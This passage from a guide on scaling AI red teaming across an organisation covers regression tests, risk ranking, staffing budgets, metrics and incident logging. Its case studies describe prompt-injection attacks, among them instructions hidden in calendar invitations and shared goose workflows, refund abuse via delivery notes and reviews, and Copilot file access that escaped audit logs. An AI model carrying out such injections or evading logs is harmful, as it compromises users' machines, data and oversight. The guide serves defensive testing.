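The study also doesn't show how well the retrained detector would handle attacks from other sources. The attacks in the final test came from the same collection as those that started the process, and Chen and colleagues call for a harder test set. The retraining in *PIDS-Bench* showed that a detector can fit its own tests without becoming much better at detection.

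### Turning findings into permanent tests

Every confirmed finding should become a permanent test, because a later change can bring the fault back. For example, a developer might rewrite the refund tool and leave out the policy check. The team saves the exact input, the channel it came through, the forbidden outcome and the harmless control, and runs the test on each code change.

An attack that works only some of the time needs several runs to check whether the fault has returned. If it has, and the attack again works in 35% of runs, seven runs have a 95% chance of including at least one success. An attack that works 10% of the time needs 29 runs for the same chance. Testing 30 findings seven times each on the whole assistant would cost about £4.

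Promptfoo can automatically rerun tests that failed earlier, but it may not rerun all of them. According to Promptfoo's *Retry Strategy*, it combines old failures with new attacks, removes duplicates and keeps only a set number of the most relevant. It stores the failures in a database on the machine that ran the test. Many pipelines start each run on a fresh machine, where that database would be empty. The shop should therefore keep its permanent tests in a file alongside the code.

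The score on these tests will soon approach 100%, because the team has fixed every fault in the set. The team should report this score separately from the detection rate. Otherwise, each fix would make the guardrail look better at catching new attacks.

To find out whether a fix stops more than the attacks it was based on, someone who didn't work on it should write new attacks with the same goal but different wording, languages and channels. If the shop retrains its guardrail on 40 versions of the delivery note, and it then catches 39 of those but only 11 of 20 new attacks, it has mostly learned the examples. New attacks can also test a permission check. If the new refund rule blocks all 20 attacks through delivery notes but an attack in a product review still gets a refund, the review probably triggered a second tool that the developers forgot to change. The new attacks can then join the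 permanent tests, but the next fix will need another unseen set, along with new harmless messages.

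## Spreading red teaming across an organisation

A team that looks after one assistant can test it every night and attack it by hand before each major release, but few organisations have enough trained red teamers to do this for every AI application they run. Microsoft has had this problem for years. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 80 operations, or planned attack exercises, and describes how the number of products made fully manual testing impractical. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, and the rest were plugins and copilots (Microsoft's name for its assistants).

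Microsoft's AI Red Team increased its operations from 67 in 2024, as DIGIT reported, to more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026). Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. The red team probably attacked only a small share of what Microsoft released, but these figures don't give the exact share because the periods differ and one operation can cover several features.

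An organisation in this position has to decide which applications its specialists will attack, and what minimum of testing the others will get.

### Listing and ranking the applications

The inventory should record each application's owner, its model, the data it can read, the tools it can use, who can write text that reaches it, and the dates of its last major change and last test. Managers will forget some applications, so the security team should also check model providers' bills, access keys and purchasing records. The inventory should include purchased software, because a supplier may add an AI assistant to a product the company has used for years. Microsoft now has rules for deploying other companies' AI applications, and its teams record each one's intended uses, operating context and known limitations in an internal registry.

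The team can then score each application from 0 to 2 on three properties:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data access | Public information | Internal documents | Personal data, payment data or secrets |
| Power to act | Only writes text | Acts after a person approves, or in ways that are easy to undo | Acts alone, with effects that are hard to undo |
| Exposure | Reads only text from trusted staff | Reads some text from outsiders | Anyone can write to it |

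An application ranks high if it scores 2 for data or power and at least 1 for exposure. It ranks low if it scores 0 for both data and power, and medium otherwise. The shop's order assistant ranks high because it scores 2 on everything. An agent that reads suppliers' emailed invoices and schedules payments also ranks high, but it has no public page, so a team that looked only at the organisation's public websites would miss it. Simply adding the scores would give 2 points to both a public chatbot that gives opening hours and an internal assistant that reads staff records.

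Product teams know their applications best, but they may not know what counts as high risk. Microsoft asks employees a small set of factual questions and uses the answers to select the requirements automatically. It has also added quality checks on these assessments. A retailer could ask "Can the application issue refunds?" and compare a sample of the answers with the tools' real permissions. The ranking needs updating whenever an application gains a tool or a data source. For example, the opening-hours chatbot would go from low to high risk as soon as someone connected it to refunds.

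The three scores don't cover every kind of harm. A system that warns warehouse workers about moving machinery might score low on data and power, yet a missed warning could lead to an injury. Microsoft separately reviews uses that could cause serious injury, restrict human rights or affect a person's legal status or life opportunities. It handled more than 450 such cases between July 2025 and June 2026.

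### Sixty applications and four specialists

Suppose a retail group that owns the shop has 60 AI applications, of which 12 rank high, 18 medium and 30 low. It employs four specialists. Each works 1,600 hours a year and spends a quarter of that on meetings, training and administration, which leaves 4,800 hours between them. These figures are illustrative.

The group wants each high-ranked application to get a full attack test every year and a shorter retest after each major change. It expects two major changes a year, which brings the total to 240 hours per application a year. Testing all 60 applications this way would take 14,400 hours, three times what the specialists have.

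The group therefore sets lower minimums for the rest. Teams with medium-ranked applications run shared automated tests on their own changes, and a specialist spends a week each year reviewing the results and attacking whatever looks weakest. Teams with low-ranked applications run the shared tests before release, and the specialists spot-check six of the 30.

| Specialists' work | Calculation | Hours a year |
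|---|---|---|
| Full tests, high rank | 12 × 160 | 1,920 |
| Retests after major changes, high rank | 12 × 2 × 40 | 960 |
| Reviews, medium rank | 18 × 40 | 720 |
| Spot checks, low rank | 6 × 10 | 60 |
| Maintaining the shared tests | | 600 |
| Confirming fixes and training other testers | | 500 |
| Outside reports and incidents | | 400 |
| Total | | 5,160 |

The plan is 360 hours over budget. The group could drop nine of the 24 retests, but those cover the most dangerous applications just after they have changed. It could drop nine of the 18 medium reviews instead, or pay outside testers for 45 days, which would cost £31,500 at the earlier rate of £700 a day.

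If the organisation drops the reviews, 33 of the 60 applications (nine ranked medium and 24 ranked low) will go a year without a specialist looking at them. A high-ranked application that ships a change every week will still have about 50 releases a year that only the automated tests check. OWASP AI Exchange advises setting minimum coverage before testing starts and reporting what remains untested, so the annual report to management should list the 33 applications by name.

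The plan also depends on a complete inventory. If a search of the bills found five more high-ranked applications, they would need 1,200 hours a year, which is one specialist's whole capacity.

### Who should do the testing

Most large organisations combine several kinds of tester, because each tends to miss different things.

| Who tests | Tends to find | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Central team | Attacks that cross several systems, and weaknesses that recur in different products | Business rules that only the product team knows, and changes between visits |
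| Product teams with shared tools | Known attacks, and old faults that return | Attacks that need a new idea |
| Trained testers inside product teams | Misuse of business rules, and design faults while they are still cheap to fix | Faults that the whole team takes for granted or would prefer to play down |
| Outside testers and bounties | Mistaken assumptions that insiders share, and problems in unfamiliar languages or subjects | Internal systems they can't reach, and flaws that earn no reward |

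Google has a central AI red team alongside its traditional one. Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026) explain in *How Google Does It* that the two teams sometimes work together, for example when the AI team needs access to an internal system before it can attack. They report that the vast majority of AI security issues appear only when a model is part of a product and can act. This is a reason for an AI red team to include people who understand ordinary software as well as models.

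*Automating the Adversary*, written around November 2024, describes fuzzai, a shared internal library at the business software company Salesforce. The library rewrites attacks, sends them to a product and judges the replies. It led to nearly 60 findings across eight Salesforce technologies, which the product teams then triaged. Salesforce also used it to improve a prompt injection detector, cutting the false-positive rate to a third of the previous model's. The model that rewrites attacks sometimes refuses, or answers the request instead of rewriting it, so Salesforce added checks on the rewritten text. Because a shared tool needs this kind of maintenance, the retail group budgets 600 hours for it.

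Product teams also have to be ready to use such a tool. Salesforce lists four requirements for a test: good data, a way to call the product from a program, an agreed classification of outputs, and a test plan. Teams also need some training in reading the results. In TechTarget Japan's *プロンプトインジェクションはなぜ防げない？* ("Why can't prompt injection be prevented?", 2026), Jason Ross of Salesforce recommends testing how a model behaves instead of hunting for a specific bug. A developer used to conventional tests might take one clean run as a pass, even though an attack may work only some of the time.

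Singapore's government offers shared testing to its public agencies. In *What is Responsible AI?*, GovTech Singapore describes two services, Litmus for testing applications and Sentinel for guardrails, and says that Litmus can run inside an agency's developer pipeline. Adding one test to a shared service can protect many agencies, but if the service omits an attack, all of them may go untested against it.

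Microsoft places "champions", employees with extra training in responsible AI, in its product groups. More than 3,000 engineers attended its workshops on threats to AI agents. After launching an image generator in 2025, one product team built its own testing platform and used it alongside the central tests for the next version. If the retail group trained one person in each of its 18 medium-ranked teams and gave them four hours a week for 46 weeks, it would gain 3,312 hours of testing a year. That is nearly as much time as three specialists have, but these testers would be less experienced and may hesitate to criticise their colleagues' work.

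Outsiders can supply what the organisation lacks. In the year covered by its 2026 report, Microsoft worked with ten firms that do general AI testing and eight firms and government institutes with expertise in areas such as biological and cyber weapons. It has also set up an alliance with 18 universities. Siva Kumar's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026) presents this as a way to identify emerging risks with the help of regional experts. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) brought together more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries to test applications for data leaks. Salesforce runs bounties that reward both outsiders and its own developers for reporting flaws. Its *Ethical hacking practices build trust* says outside vendors cover risks its internal red teaming may have missed.

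Reports from outsiders take time to sort. Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and just over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. In its breakdown of cases, 28% were not vulnerabilities, 7.4% were not safety harms, and staff couldn't reproduce another 4.5%. If the retail group opened a bounty and received 400 reports a year, sorting them at 45 minutes each would take 300 of the 400 hours it has set aside for reports and incidents.

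### Three attempts at Block

*How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent*, from Block, discusses failed attacks at length, which accounts of red teaming seldom do. Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, wanted to know whether an attacker could use goose, Block's open-source AI agent, to take over an employee's laptop.

The red team began by hiding instructions in calendar invitations, hoping that employees would ask goose about their day. The calendar service limited the team to about 50 invitations a day, which rehearsals hadn't revealed because the limit doesn't apply to invitations within a company. After about five days, no attack had worked. Block says this was because employees could choose among many models, so an attack tuned to one might fail on another, and because an update had made the calendar extension likely to miss the planted event.

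Next, the team invited employees to a fake training session and walked them through a shared goose workflow that contained hidden instructions. Several requests reached the team's server, but a typo in the attack stopped the final program from running. For the third attempt, the team contacted goose's developers while posing as a user reporting a bug. An employee opened the workflow, and an imitation of data-stealing malware ran on the laptop. Block's detection and response team noticed the activity and isolated the machine.

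If the exercise had ended after the first week, Block might have concluded that goose could resist such attacks. A nightly list of prompts would probably also have missed the successful attack, because it depended on persuading a person to open something. The exercise took several campaigns against one agent, and the retail group couldn't run that many against each of its 12 high-ranked applications. One compromised laptop doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

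Block made several changes in response to the results. Its employees' calendars no longer show invitations from unknown outsiders until the employee acknowledges them. Goose now displays the instructions in a shared workflow before loading it and strips out invisible characters. Block also added steps for AI attacks to its incident procedures.

### Who may accept a risk or block a release

According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, Microsoft's red team finds risks and its product teams fix them. Someone else has to decide what happens when a product team can't or won't fix a flaw before the launch date. The red team is poorly placed to decide because it doesn't know what a delay would cost, and the product manager, who does know, has an interest in launching on time.

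The retail group could let a product's owner accept low-severity risks and a department head accept medium ones. An executive who would answer for the loss should decide whether to accept a high-severity risk. Whoever accepts a risk should sign a record that gives the reason, any temporary protection and an expiry date, perhaps 90 days away. Without an expiry date, a risk accepted for a two-week trial can stay in place for years. The head of security should be able to block the release of a high-ranked application, and only a named executive should be able to overrule the block, in writing.

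The executive shouldn't accept a risk just because the attack rarely worked in testing. OWASP AI Exchange warns against dismissing severe outcomes solely because testers seldom saw them. An attack that works once in 300 attempts would cost an attacker about £6 per success, at the 2p per attempt assumed earlier.

An organisation can also limit a release instead of blocking it. Microsoft first offered Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, through an early-access programme in March 2026 and released it generally in June. The shop could similarly launch a new assistant for 1% of customers, or without the refund tool.

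Someone also needs to be responsible for decisions that block more legitimate use. Microsoft's image team made a child-safety filter stricter even though this produced some false positives, which it judged acceptable given the risk. A shop might decide differently about a filter on messages about late parcels.

### Measures that help and measures that mislead

The share of high-ranked applications tested since their last major change is probably the most useful figure for management. If all 12 high-ranked applications have had their annual test but three have gained new tools since then, the figure is 75%. Every team should count the same things as major changes, such as a new model, tool or source of data.

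Time to fix is useful if it includes flaws that remain open. Suppose testers report 16 flaws in the spring. Teams fix ten of them within 30 days, and the other six are still open in the autumn. The median time to fix is 12 days, which looks excellent because it covers only the ten fixed flaws. Reporting that teams fixed 63% of all flaws within 30 days would also account for the six still open. A fix should count only after someone has repeated the attack and it has failed.

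Repeat findings show whether the organisation is learning. If testers find three assistants that rely on written instructions to control refunds, fixing each one separately will not stop the next team from making the same mistake, but a shared refund tool with its own permission check would. The group should therefore record the cause of each finding and count how often it recurs in other applications.

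The number of prompts sent is a poor measure, because an automated tool can send a million rewordings of one attack over a weekend, all of them to the opening-hours chatbot. The number of findings is ambiguous, because it may rise when testers improve or when products get worse, and a team rewarded for it will report trivial flaws. Salesforce's tool produced nearly 60 findings, but that figure doesn't measure how serious they were or how many the company fixed. Microsoft's 50% increase in operations measures activity, and the number of products that needed testing may have grown faster.

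An average attack success rate for the whole organisation combines results from applications with different goals, attackers and judges, and a team could lower it by adding tests that are easy to pass. Microsoft reports that its researchers found significant validity gaps in commonly used red-teaming metrics.

### Storing attacks and informing incident responders

A collection of attacks that work on the company's live systems would be valuable to a criminal, so the group should keep the exact text of each attack in a restricted store that records who opens it. The developer's ticket can describe the weakness and link to the text. Keeping the text out of the ticket also helps protect the AI assistants that many companies now use to search or summarise tickets, because an attack pasted into a ticket could affect them.

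Developers fixing a flaw need the full attack, but other product teams usually need only its cause, the kind of channel it used and the control that stopped it. Google's red team shares its results with the teams concerned as "attack narratives". A narrative probably helps other teams more than a list of prompts, because it shows how several small weaknesses combined. Vendors may need the exact text to repair a guardrail, but they shouldn't receive secret test items.

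The group can publish some of its attacks. Microsoft, for example, helped to produce an open dataset of more than 200,000 attack prompts. Before publishing, the group should remove customer data and internal names and check that none of the attacks still works on a live system. Storage rules should also protect staff from disturbing material. Salesforce tested image guardrails with automated judges so that employees didn't have to look at the harmful pictures.

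Incident responders, the people who investigate and contain attacks, need to know what each successful test looked like in the logs. At Google, red teamers must keep a detailed log of everything they do. Fabian and Rosenblatt explain that defenders use it to tell tests from real attacks, and that both teams later compare it with what the defenders noticed and missed. The retail group could make the same comparison after every full test. If responders noticed only 11 of 20 successful attacks, the group could use the other nine to see where it needs new alerts.

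Logs can be incomplete. Outside researchers found that attackers could use Microsoft's Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in the customer's audit log. A separate logging system had captured the activity, so Microsoft could search more than 90 million log records for victims. It found no evidence of harm to customers and fixed the fault. A red team can find such gaps by checking whether each of its actions appears in the log that responders would use.

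Microsoft has written incident procedures for 13 topics, and its staff practise them in drills. A one-page procedure might be enough for the order assistant. It would cover who can switch off the refund tool at night, how to find every conversation in which the assistant read a hostile review, and who contacts the affected customers. The red team can then test the procedure by planting a hostile review one evening and timing how long it takes someone to remove it.

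### Laws and standards

Few legal duties mention AI red teaming directly. According to Mindgard's *What is AI Red Teaming?*, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required documented adversarial testing since 2 August 2025, but only for general-purpose models with systemic risk. This duty falls on the models' providers, so it would not normally apply to a retailer that builds an assistant on someone else's model. The Act has separate requirements for high-risk uses, which include some recruitment tools. Mindgard sells red teaming, so the group's lawyers should check the Act itself to see which requirements apply to each application in the inventory, and when they take effect.

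Other documents are voluntary. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), from Singapore's IMDA, provides guidelines that draw on real tests by more than 30 companies. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft holds ISO 42001 certification for products including Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot. This certification concerns how a company manages its AI systems, so a buyer still needs test results to know whether a particular guardrail stops attacks.

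A contract with a large customer or an insurer may require proof of testing that the law does not. The group can prepare by keeping the signed scope, the versions tested, the results, the retests and any accepted risks for each application.
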